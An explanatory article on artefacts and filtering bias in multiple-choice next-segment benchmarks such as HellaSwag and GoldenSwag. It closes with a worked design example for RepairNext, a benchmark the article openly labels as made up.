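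Cleaning up the language did not make the questions harder to answer from the endings alone. For 39% of all the questions, at least seven of the ten models chose the right ending without the context. Among the 2,601 questions that passed the first nine filters, the figure was 41%. This may be partly because the share of WikiHow questions grew, and models do better on those without the context.

Small models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and large models scored higher. The revised study's results for different kinds of fault suggest why. Qwen 2.5 32B, scored by likelihood, got 84% of all HellaSwag questions right, but only 79% of those with ungrammatical contexts and 73% of those with incoherent contexts. Deleting such questions raises its score. The small Llama 3.2 1B also did worse on questions with ungrammatical contexts (59%, against 62% overall), but better on those with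 an ungrammatical distractor (65%). The last filter lowered the small models' scores more, because they had relied more heavily on cues in the endings.

In the revised version of the study, Chizhov and colleagues warn against this kind of filtering because it would remove most of the ActivityNet questions and leave a narrow set of tutorials that is a poor test of a model's abilities. They recommend using their BenCheck package to audit a benchmark rather than to choose which questions to delete. GoldenSwag's small size also makes its scores less precise. The margin of error for a model that scores 50% is about 2.5 points, compared with one point on the full set.

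### How models can fall below chance

When shown only the endings, without the context, small models scored below 25% on GoldenSwag, which is worse than random guessing. This happened because the filter deleted only the questions whose endings point to the right answer.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with four endings each. In 400 of them a cue points to the gold ending, in 200 a cue points to a distractor, and the other 400 have no cue. A model that sees only the endings and follows the cues gets the first 400 right, the next 200 wrong and a quarter of the rest right by chance, for a score of 50%. If the builder deletes the 400 questions with helpful cues, the model gets 100 of the remaining 600 right, or about 17%, which is below the 25% expected by chance because the 200 misleading cues are still there.

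The misleading cues also affect the ordinary scores. Suppose a small model understands 20% of the questions and a large one 90%, regardless of the cues in each question, and both choose based on the endings alone when they don't understand.

| Questions in the set | Endings only | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 600, without the helpful cues | 16.7% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
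| 400, without any cues | 25% | 40% | 92.5% |

The gap between the models is 35 points on the full set, which understates the difference in understanding because the cues help the small model more. The gap is 58 points on the 600 questions but 52.5 points on questions without cues, so one-sided filtering has made the small model look worse than it is.

A builder could reduce the problem by deleting every question on which most models choose the same ending without the context, whether or not that ending is the gold one. Chizhov and colleagues' results suggest that this would remove many questions, since all ten models were wrong on a quarter of HellaSwag's questions when they couldn't see the context. An ending-only score of 25% wouldn't prove that the cues were gone, though. In the example, deleting only 333 of the questions with helpful cues would bring the score to exactly 25% but leave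 267 questions with either a helpful or a misleading cue.

AFLite partly corrects itself because it trains new classifiers in each round. Once the helpful cues are rare, the remaining cues mostly point to wrong answers, and a new classifier can learn to choose against them. This makes the questions with misleading cues predictable, so AFLite deletes them too. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested a similar case with artificial data. They gave most of the data points a feature that revealed the label, then flipped the labels of some of these points. AFLite removed most of the flipped points. GoldenSwag's filter couldn't make this correction because it used the answers of fixed language models once.

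### Whether a filtered test is fair

Chizhov and colleagues used the eight small models in their study to help choose GoldenSwag's questions, then tested the same models on the benchmark. This would have put those models at a disadvantage even if they had used no cues.

Suppose two models, A and B, each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, and 100 of their 200 mistakes are on the same questions. If a builder deletes every question A gets right, A scores 0% on the remaining 200 and B scores 50%. If the builder filtered with B instead, the scores would be reversed. A newly trained copy of A wouldn't score exactly 0%, but it would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

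Phang and colleagues measured this effect with 18 filter models on SNLI, MultiNLI, Social IQa and Cosmos QA, a reading test that requires common sense. Their version of AFLite trained its classifiers only on training questions, then deleted evaluation questions that passed the same threshold. In most cases, the first round deleted more than half of the evaluation questions.

The models' ranking changed most on SNLI and MultiNLI, and some of those changes are probably noise. On Cosmos QA and Social IQa, the stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering.

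Noise doesn't explain why filtering penalises models related to the filter model. When Phang and colleagues filtered a dataset with the same pretrained model that they then tested, the model's rank never improved. Nearly every model fell several places, except the weakest, which already ranked last. The researchers had fine-tuned the tested copy separately from the one used for filtering, so the shared weaknesses must have come from pretraining.

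They found the same sign in ANLI, a dataset of questions that crowd workers wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds, and it later scored markedly below chance on both rounds' questions, while most other models scored about at chance.

The stronger the filter model, the less people agreed on the answers to the questions that remained. Five people had labelled each evaluation question in SNLI and MultiNLI, and they agreed closely on the questions that AFLite deleted in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for the remaining questions and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide, because a single "correct" answer hides the disagreement.

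They also suggest filtering with several models at once, which might spread the penalty more evenly. This would take more computation, and the filter would still favour disputed questions, as it did with every model used.

This applies to any benchmark whose builders keep the questions that one model fails. Unless people check the questions afterwards, as they did for HellaSwag, a low score for the filter model or a related model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

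### Evidence from current language models

Phang and colleagues mostly tested models related to BERT, and didn't test any of the language models that people now use as chatbots. More recent studies raise the same concern about different kinds of test.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families to filter its questions. To check for bias, its builders compared 15 models from those families with three that had played no part in the filtering (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). Two of the five families scored notably higher. The builders attribute this to those families' known strength in safety training, an explanation that a comparison of averages can't rule out.

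They therefore also ran a better test. They took each model's score on each of the 2,345 questions and subtracted the model's average and the question's average, which removes differences in quality between models and in difficulty between questions. They then checked whether a model family's remaining scores differed between the questions its own model had filtered and the rest. The same calculation would show whether a next-segment benchmark is unfairly hard for the relatives of its filter model.

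Models can also gain an advantage from writing the test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that when language models both wrote and judged translation tests, each ranked itself higher than the other models ranked it. The researchers think a model handles the quirks of its own text better than its competitors do. The bias mattered less when a frontier model tested much weaker open models, because the quality gap was so large. In a next-segment benchmark scored by likelihood, writing the test would probably put a model at a disadvantage, since a language model tends to prefer its own distractors to the human ending.

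Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, designed a procedure that rewords MMLU questions without changing their meaning, to lower or raise one model's score while affecting others as little as possible. A filter that keeps the questions one model gets wrong can have a similar effect by accident.

Filtering may also work only against the model used for filtering. Ovcharov filtered an exam with Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.6 could still answer many questions in the filtered exam from the options alone. None of these studies repeats Phang and colleagues' full comparison with current models on a next-segment benchmark, so the size of the penalty for those models on such a benchmark is unknown.

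### Does filtering remove artefacts or only the ones a model can detect?

Le Bras and colleagues argue that AFLite can remove artefacts that no one has identified. Earlier methods targeted known problems, such as the negations in SNLI's false hypotheses, so researchers had to notice the problems first. To test AFLite, Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three models and trained RoBERTa on each version. The table shows accuracy on each filtered test set, where chance is about 33%.

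| Filter model | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

Filtering removed many cues, since the score from the hypotheses alone fell by more than 23 points. But even after RoBERTa had done the filtering, a new RoBERTa still beat chance by 15 points without reading the premise.

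The last two rows suggest that a stronger filter removes more than cues in the hypotheses. When RoBERTa replaced BERT as the filter, RoBERTa's score with the full question fell by almost nine points, but its score from the hypotheses alone fell by only one. Most of the additional drop must therefore have come from removing something else, perhaps cues that depend on both sentences or questions that were easy for good reasons. Human accuracy also fell, by 10 points in all, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete genuinely easy questions.

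The paper's best evidence that the deleted cues were harmful comes from HANS, a test designed to catch models that call a hypothesis true because its words also appear in the premise. On its three types of question, RoBERTa scored 88%, 28% and 22% after training on all of SNLI, and 94%, 46% and 39% after training on a filtered third of it. After training on a random third, it scored 57%, 20% and 14%. On seven other kinds of question, filtering changed the scores by less than three points. These results support filtering a training set, but they don't show that a filtered test set measures understanding better.

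Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, define artefacts without reference to any model. In their view, no single word should reveal the answer to a question about language, because a word's meaning depends on its context. Any word that is more common with one answer than another is therefore an artefact, even "amazing" in a positive film review. For a word that occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat{p}$ of them with a given answer, they compute

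$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected by chance. In a four-way benchmark, $p_0$ is 0.25. If 30% of a word's occurrences are in gold endings, $z$ is about 1.2 for a word that occurs 100 times and about 11.5 for one that occurs 10,000 times. Someone who tests tens of thousands of words needs a $z$ of about 5 to be confident that a result isn't luck. SWAG's clearest giveaway words, such as "dotted", occurred so rarely that they would fail this test.

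The test detects small biases in common words. In SNLI, the strongest evidence for the "might be true" class came from "for" and "to". When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI only a single word, words with a high $z$ raised its probability for the associated answer by 8 to 15 points more than words with a low $z$. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove these biases. If writers discard a share $r$ of the examples that pair a word with one of two possible answers, the word's share with the other answer approaches $1/(2 - r)$ as they write more examples. When $r$ is one half, that share is two thirds.

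A builder can run this test after filtering, and it doesn't depend on which model did the filtering. However, it finds only features that someone has chosen to count. It would miss the sentiment match in WinoGrande's monkey question, where neither "exciting" nor "dull" gives the answer on its own.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that filtering cannot solve the problem. A training set of four phrases might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and it may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but longer phrases could then cause the same problem. If the builder balanced every combination up to the length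 of the longest text, nothing in the data would predict the label and a model couldn't learn the task.

Stronger models keep learning cues that earlier filters missed. Schwartz and Stanovsky list six filtered datasets on which models improved greatly, usually within a year or two. Besides SWAG and HellaSwag, the list includes WinoGrande, where the best score rose from 79% to 90%. Some of these gains may come from better understanding, so the figures alone don't prove that the models used artefacts. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that filtering removes some cues and can help models generalise.

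They add that some of the patterns are worth keeping. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume so. If a filter deletes every question with this answer, most of the remaining gift questions will be ones in which someone is unhappy with a gift, and a model with sensible expectations would do worse on them than one that guesses at random. Some of the misleading cues in GoldenSwag could have arisen this way.

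The dispute matters less for a test set than for training data, because models don't need to learn from a test set. The filter's input matters more. AFLite used vectors for whole questions in both WinoGrande and SNLI, so it could delete questions that a model had answered by understanding them. GoldenSwag's last filter gave the models only the endings, so it deleted only questions that most of them could answer without the context. Filtering on endings alone is safer for a next-segment benchmark, although it still detects only the cues that the filter's own models can use.

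## Designing a new next-segment benchmark: a worked example

Suppose a team builds a benchmark called RepairNext, in which a model reads part of a repair guide and picks the next paragraph from four options. The finished test has 1,000 items. The benchmark, its scores and its counts are made up, and only findings with a named source come from real work.

One item comes from a guide to replacing a washing machine's drain pump. In the context, the reader unplugs the machine, closes the tap and takes off the bottom panel. The old pump is visible, with its hoses still attached. The table gives the four options in shortened form.

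| Next paragraph | Source | Why it is right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a tray under the pump, loosen the hose clamp and let the water run out. | gold ending | The hoses still hold water. |
| Refit the bottom panel, run a short rinse and look for leaks. | later in the same guide | The old pump is still in place. |
| Pull the old pump off its mount and push the new one in. | language model | This skips the hoses. |
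| Unplug the machine and close the tap before you touch any wires. | language model | The reader has already done this. |

### What to claim, and which text to use

The team claims only that the test measures whether a model can work out the next step of a household repair from the steps already taken. Calling this "common sense" would require evidence from outside the benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) looked for such evidence on HellaSwag and three similar tests. The study scored 23 open models on the four benchmarks, on a repaired version of each, and on eight other tasks that need everyday knowledge, such as tracking what a character wrongly believes. The benchmark scores consistently improved predictions of unseen model families' results on only three of the eight tasks. The repaired versions, including GoldenSwag, mostly ranked the models in the same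 order as the originals and predicted results on the other tasks no better.

Removing artefacts therefore won't establish the claim, so the team chooses an outside task before starting. Repairers will stop halfway through 100 real repairs, each model will write the next instruction, and the repairers will grade it. If RepairNext scores don't predict these grades better than model size and a general exam score do, the team will describe RepairNext only as a test on repair guides.

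Guides already on the web are free, but models have probably been trained on them. Guides posted last month are less likely to be in the training data, though many copy older ones. The team pays repairers to write 600 new guides and takes five contexts from each, which gives 3,000 candidate items. It will keep at most three per guide, because a model that gets one washing machine item right will tend to get the others right too.

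### Pass marks before the first ending

The team sets its pass marks before anyone writes an ending, because it will be tempted to accept a poor result once it has paid for 1,000 items. The ending-only score should be 25%. If a model has nothing to go on, its score on 1,000 items will fall within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1000}} \approx 0.027$$

of 25% in 95 tests out of 100, so the pass range is 22.3% to 27.7%. With 400 items the margin would be 4.2 points. Ovcharov first tested his filtered judges' exam on 400 questions, where nine models seemed to be at chance. Only the full set of 8,128 showed the small differences between them.

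Even with 1,000 items, a benchmark with a true ending-only score of 28% would pass about four times in ten. The test detects a leak nine times in ten only if the true score is at least about 29.5%. Correlation between items from the same guide also widens the margin, from 2.7 to 2.9 points with three items per guide and a correlation of 0.1.

A score below the range is also a failure, because anyone who knows that a model tends to avoid the right option can use the model's choices to find it. When Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 exam questions with correct answers to other questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the options alone fell from 38.6% to 16.8%.

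A habit of choosing one position can also look like a leak. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on Ovcharov's filtered exam without seeing the questions, but only because it answered A to 92% of them and A was right 29% of the time. The RepairNext team therefore shows each item four times, with the gold ending in a different position each time. If a model ignores what the endings say and chooses the four positions with probabilities $q_1$ to $q_4$, its average score is

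$$\frac{q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

however strong its habit is.

The team runs the ending-only test in two ways. First, three language models that take no part in the filtering answer the items without any training on them. Second, the team fine-tunes a small model, the probe, on four fifths of the endings and their answers and scores it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been held out once. All items from one guide stay in the same fifth.

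The probe follows a proposal by Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They tested a model on two benchmarks of questions about images or videos, with the visuals hidden. Before training on the test sets, the model scored 24.2% on MMStar's multiple-choice questions and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's. After training on the other questions in each test set, it scored 29.5% and 39.1%. VSI-Bench therefore contained patterns that the model could learn from the test questions but did not use before that training.

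| Test | Who runs it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ending only, no training | three models not used for filtering | 22.3% to 27.7% each |
| Ending only, trained probe | a small model from another family | 22.3% to 27.7% |
| Length rank of the gold ending | a program | each of the four ranks in 22.3% to 27.7% of items |
| Choosing the ending with most words in common with the context | a program | at most 30% |
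| Second right endings | five new people on each of 300 items | at most 3% of items |
| Human score, majority vote | the same five people | at least 90% |

The limit for shared words is looser because the next step of a repair often involves the same parts. The length test is easy, and even HellaSwag would probably pass it.

Careful editing can't replace the ending-only tests. Chizhov and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on the English part of *Global PIQA*, which has two options per question and much cleaner language than the original PIQA. The model scored 84.6% with the question and 79.7% without it. The margins of error are wide because there are only 100 questions, but 79.7% is still well above the 50% expected by chance.

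### One writer for all four endings

Each item gets one later paragraph from the same guide and two machine-written paragraphs. The later paragraph comes from two to six paragraphs further on and shares the guide's parts and tools. The team removes its step numbers and words such as "finally". The machine-written paragraphs can contain a particular mistake.

For the machine-written paragraphs, the team follows a rule from *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, that every wrong option must be the answer someone would reach by a mistake the writer can name. RepairNext uses three mistakes: skipping a necessary step, repeating a finished one, and using a part that the reader has already removed. The model writes eight wrong paragraphs per context. Two go into the item and six are kept in reserve.

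Using several writer models would add less variety than one might expect. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that wrong options written by different language models resembled one another but generally not those written by people. The team therefore uses one open-weight model, which it can store and rerun later. It picks a family that it does not plan to rank, because a model may have an advantage on options it wrote itself. Ovcharov found that Sonnet 4.6, without seeing the questions, scored 38.1% on 113 items whose wrong options it had written, and 27.4% on the same items with the original options. The sample is too small to confirm the advantage, but the risk is easy to avoid.

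The same model then rewrites all four paragraphs, including the gold ending, to between 55 and 65 words each. It gets one paragraph at a time, without the context or a label marking the gold ending, so it can't make the gold ending fit better. It must keep the names of parts and all measurements and add no facts.

After rewriting, the gold ending is no longer the text that really came next, so the benchmark tests whether a model recognises the right step and no longer whether it can predict a repairer's words. Rewriting can also spoil a good answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes this in RM-Bench, a test for models that grade other models' answers. RM-Bench gives each answer in three styles, and the short version of the better answer was often "condensed past usability", so that a longer answer with a small flaw was better. Errors in the original labels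 also carried over to every rewritten version. A repairer therefore compares each rewritten gold ending with the original before the item goes any further.

### Four filter models

The team filters with four models from four companies, including at least one of the strongest available. Ovcharov recommends using several vendors because his single-model filter was not effective against GPT-5.6. Balepur and colleagues found that single models' verdicts were noisier than a majority vote of three.

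Each filter model sees the four endings without the context, in eight random orders. A model that guesses has a 2.7% chance of picking the gold ending at least five times, and Ovcharov set his threshold at five. To avoid one-sided filtering like GoldenSwag's, the RepairNext team treats an item as faulty if at least two of the four models pick the same ending, right or wrong, at least five times. This would flag about 2% of clean items by chance, compared with about 37% if one model were enough.

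When an item is faulty, the team swaps in new paragraphs from the reserve and tests it again, deleting it after two failed attempts. This leaves 2,000 of the 3,000 items, which is a realistic loss. Filtering with a single model removed 32% of Ovcharov's exam, and *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) reports removing 234 of 551 items, or 42%, because at least one model could find the answer from the choices alone.

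Hiding the context from the filter models keeps items that a model can answer by understanding the repair. It should also reduce, though perhaps not remove, the penalty for models related to the filter models.

### Three checkers per item

People with some repair experience then read each item with its context and choose the best ending. The team keeps an item only if every checker chooses the gold ending. To decide how many checkers to use, the team assumes that 15% of the items have a second right ending. It also assumes that a checker chooses the gold ending half the time on those items and 95% of the time on the rest.

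| Checkers per item | Items kept | Share of kept items with a second right ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 66% | 0.7% |

It takes at least three checkers to bring the share under the 3% limit. For 2,000 items they make 6,000 judgements, which takes 300 hours at three minutes each. The estimated share assumes that checkers err independently. If they have the same mistaken idea about pumps, a third checker will help less than the table suggests.

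In the washing machine item, a paragraph telling the reader to photograph the wires would also have been a right ending, since many repairers would do that at this point. Checkers reject items with a second right ending, and the team draws 1,000 of the remaining 1,500 for the acceptance tests.

### A failed test and its repair

The three untrained models score 24.8%, 25.9% and 27.1% without the context, all within the range. The trained probe scores 41%, which is 13 points above the range and too far to be luck. Some clean benchmarks will miss the range by a fraction of a point, and a rerun on other items would show whether that was luck.

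The team first reads the 50 items that the probe answered with the most confidence and notices no pattern. It then trains a simple classifier on features that a person can interpret, as Brown and colleagues did for VSI-Bench. Their classifier showed that a model could estimate the size of an object in a video from the typical size of such objects. The RepairNext team counts features such as commas, part names, warnings and measurements, and measurements stand out. A measurement, such as "8 mm" or "12 newton metres", appears in 58% of the gold endings, 58% of the later paragraphs from the same guide, and only 10% of the machine-written endings.

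The writer model caused this by following its instructions. It kept the measurements when it rewrote a repairer's paragraph, but tended to use phrases such as "tighten firmly" when it made one up. If measurements occur independently in the four endings, a solver who picks the ending with a measurement, and guesses when several or none have one, scores 41%. The cue can therefore explain the whole leak. The untrained models missed it because they had not learned that the correct ending was more likely to contain a measurement.

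Deleting the affected items would remove too much of the benchmark. Brown and colleagues' hand-written filters for easily guessed questions removed 54% of VSI-Bench, including 86% of one question type and 2% of another. Removing the measurements from the gold endings would make them less useful as instructions, which was the problem in RM-Bench.

Adding a measurement to nearly every machine-written paragraph would reverse the cue. If 95% of them had one, a solver who picks an ending without a measurement would score 39%. Giving machine-written paragraphs a measurement only when the gold ending has one would also leave a cue, because the later paragraph from the guide would often be the only ending that differs. A solver could rule it out and score about 29%.

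Instead, the team makes a separate random draw for each machine-written paragraph, giving it a 58% chance of containing a measurement. The writer model takes the measurement from the same guide, so that an expert can't reject the paragraph for an absurd figure. The team then replaces the machine-written paragraphs in all 1,500 items and repeats the filtering and the human check, because paragraphs with real measurements are more convincing and some may now be right.

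This leaves 1,200 items. The team puts 1,000 in the test and holds back 200. The probe now scores 26.2%. A second probe, built on a different model in case the repair only hid the cue from the first, scores 26.9%. The three untrained models and the length test stay within the range. Five new people find a second right ending in eight of 300 items, or 2.7%, and their majority vote matches the gold ending 94% of the time.

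### Recent benchmarks that chose differently

*PerCoR* and the Chinese part of *HellaSwag-Pro*, both from 2025, have the same four-option format.

| | RepairNext | *PerCoR* | *HellaSwag-Pro*, Chinese items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong endings | same guide and language model | right endings of other items | language model |
| Gold ending | rewritten by the same model | original web text | written by the same model |
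| Filter models | four, without the context | one, with the context | several, with the context |
| Human check | three people per item | a sample | annotators, every item |

*PerCoR* scored each borrowed ending by its similarity to the context and the gold ending, and tried 30 settings of the scoring formula to find the one on which GPT-4o-mini did worst. It did the same with HellaSwag's English questions. On the harder of two new versions, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B lost 14 to 16 points, while human accuracy on 200 questions fell from 90% to 83%. *PerCoR* concludes that the models had been using artefacts in the old endings. That is plausible, but the new endings were evidently harder for people too. If the additional questions people got wrong were also unclear to the models, they could account for about half of the models' loss.

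On *PerCoR*, the human majority vote scored 89% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.18%. These scores don't show whether o3 reasons better than the annotators or is better at guessing which of two good endings is the original. Using three checkers per item would have removed many questions with two good endings, but *PerCoR*'s builders chose not to spend that much on 106,000 questions.

*HellaSwag-Pro* ranked Qwen-Max, although that model had written the benchmark's Chinese questions. Qwen-Max scored 93.5% on the Chinese questions and 87.6% on the English ones, while the related Qwen2.5-72B scored about 71% and 72%. Qwen-Max may just be very good at Chinese, but it may also have chosen the right endings because they resembled what it would write. RepairNext avoids this doubt by leaving its writer model's family out of the ranking.

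*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean set of exam questions with images, uses four models as a filter, as RepairNext does, but only to make the set hard. Its builders relied on people and official answer keys to check that the questions were valid. They removed every question that any of the four models answered correctly when given the full question, which left 3,466. The four models' scores on the set therefore can't be compared with other models' scores.

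### What to publish

RepairNext's results table gives each model's ending-only score beside its main score, both averaged over the four positions, so readers can see whether a later model finds a cue that the team missed.

The team also publishes the names, versions and dates of the writer model and the four filter models, and marks related models in the table. It reports how many items each step removed and the human score before and after the check.

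For every item, the release includes the guide's number, the source of each wrong ending, the intended mistake, and the answers that the filter models and checkers chose. Other researchers can then drop disputed items and rescore the models, or test whether models related to the filter models do worse on items that the filter changed.

But models may train on anything the team publishes, including the answers, so the team keeps 200 items private. If a model scores much higher on the public items than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. For a model scoring around 80%, the gap has to exceed about six points before the team can rule out luck.

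A second check needs no private items. Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked models to write it word for word. The wording of a wrong option can't be derived from the law, so a near-perfect copy suggests that the model has seen the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced such copies for 8.6% of the options and GPT-5.4 for 6.4%. When the question text was hidden, these models were no better at answering the copied questions, so exposure didn't explain their high scores there. The team repeats this check whenever it adds a new model to the table.

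### When to retire or rebuild

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 text benchmarks, recommends that builders monitor their benchmarks and set criteria for revising or retiring them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists possible reasons for retiring one, including saturation, memorisation, statistical bias and a high error rate, but doesn't set thresholds. The RepairNext team sets its thresholds at release. It will stop ranking models when several from different companies score within two points of the human score, since 1,000 items are too few to distinguish between them at that level. It will rebuild the wrong endings if any new model scores above 30% from the endings alone, and replace the items if the public and private scores come to differ by more than six points.

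In HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues proposed that when models solve the dataset, researchers should make another in the same format, using the best generator and the best filter model of the day. They argued that a high score solves only that dataset, and that the task itself, commonsense natural language inference, is solved only when nobody can make a hard set of wrong endings any more because the best generator's endings are as good as the real ones.

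Each rebuild changes the test, so a drop in score from 90% to 60% may reflect harder items, flawed items or a real gap in ability. The team can partly control for this by running the same models on the old and new versions and measuring human performance again.

Rebuilding the benchmark also takes more human checking as generators improve. Suppose a generator simply continues each context and a share $a$ of its paragraphs would be acceptable next steps. If an item needs two wrong paragraphs, a context gives a usable item with probability $(1-a)^2$. SWAG's workers called about a third of the filtered endings likely, and at that rate 44% of contexts would give a usable item. At $a = 0.9$ only 1% would, so 1,000 items would need 100,000 contexts, and people would have to check nearly all of them.

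RepairNext avoids this by asking the generator for a particular mistake, so a better generator should make the wrong endings more convincing without making them right. But this weakens the argument of Zellers and colleagues that the cycle shows when the task is solved. A model that writes perfect continuations can still write a paragraph that skips the hoses, so the team can keep making wrong endings after every model can answer the questions. If the strongest models reject each new kind of mistake and people can't think of harder ones that they still agree are wrong, another rebuild would gain little, and the team should spend its money on the 100 interrupted repairs, where a model has to write the next instruction itself.
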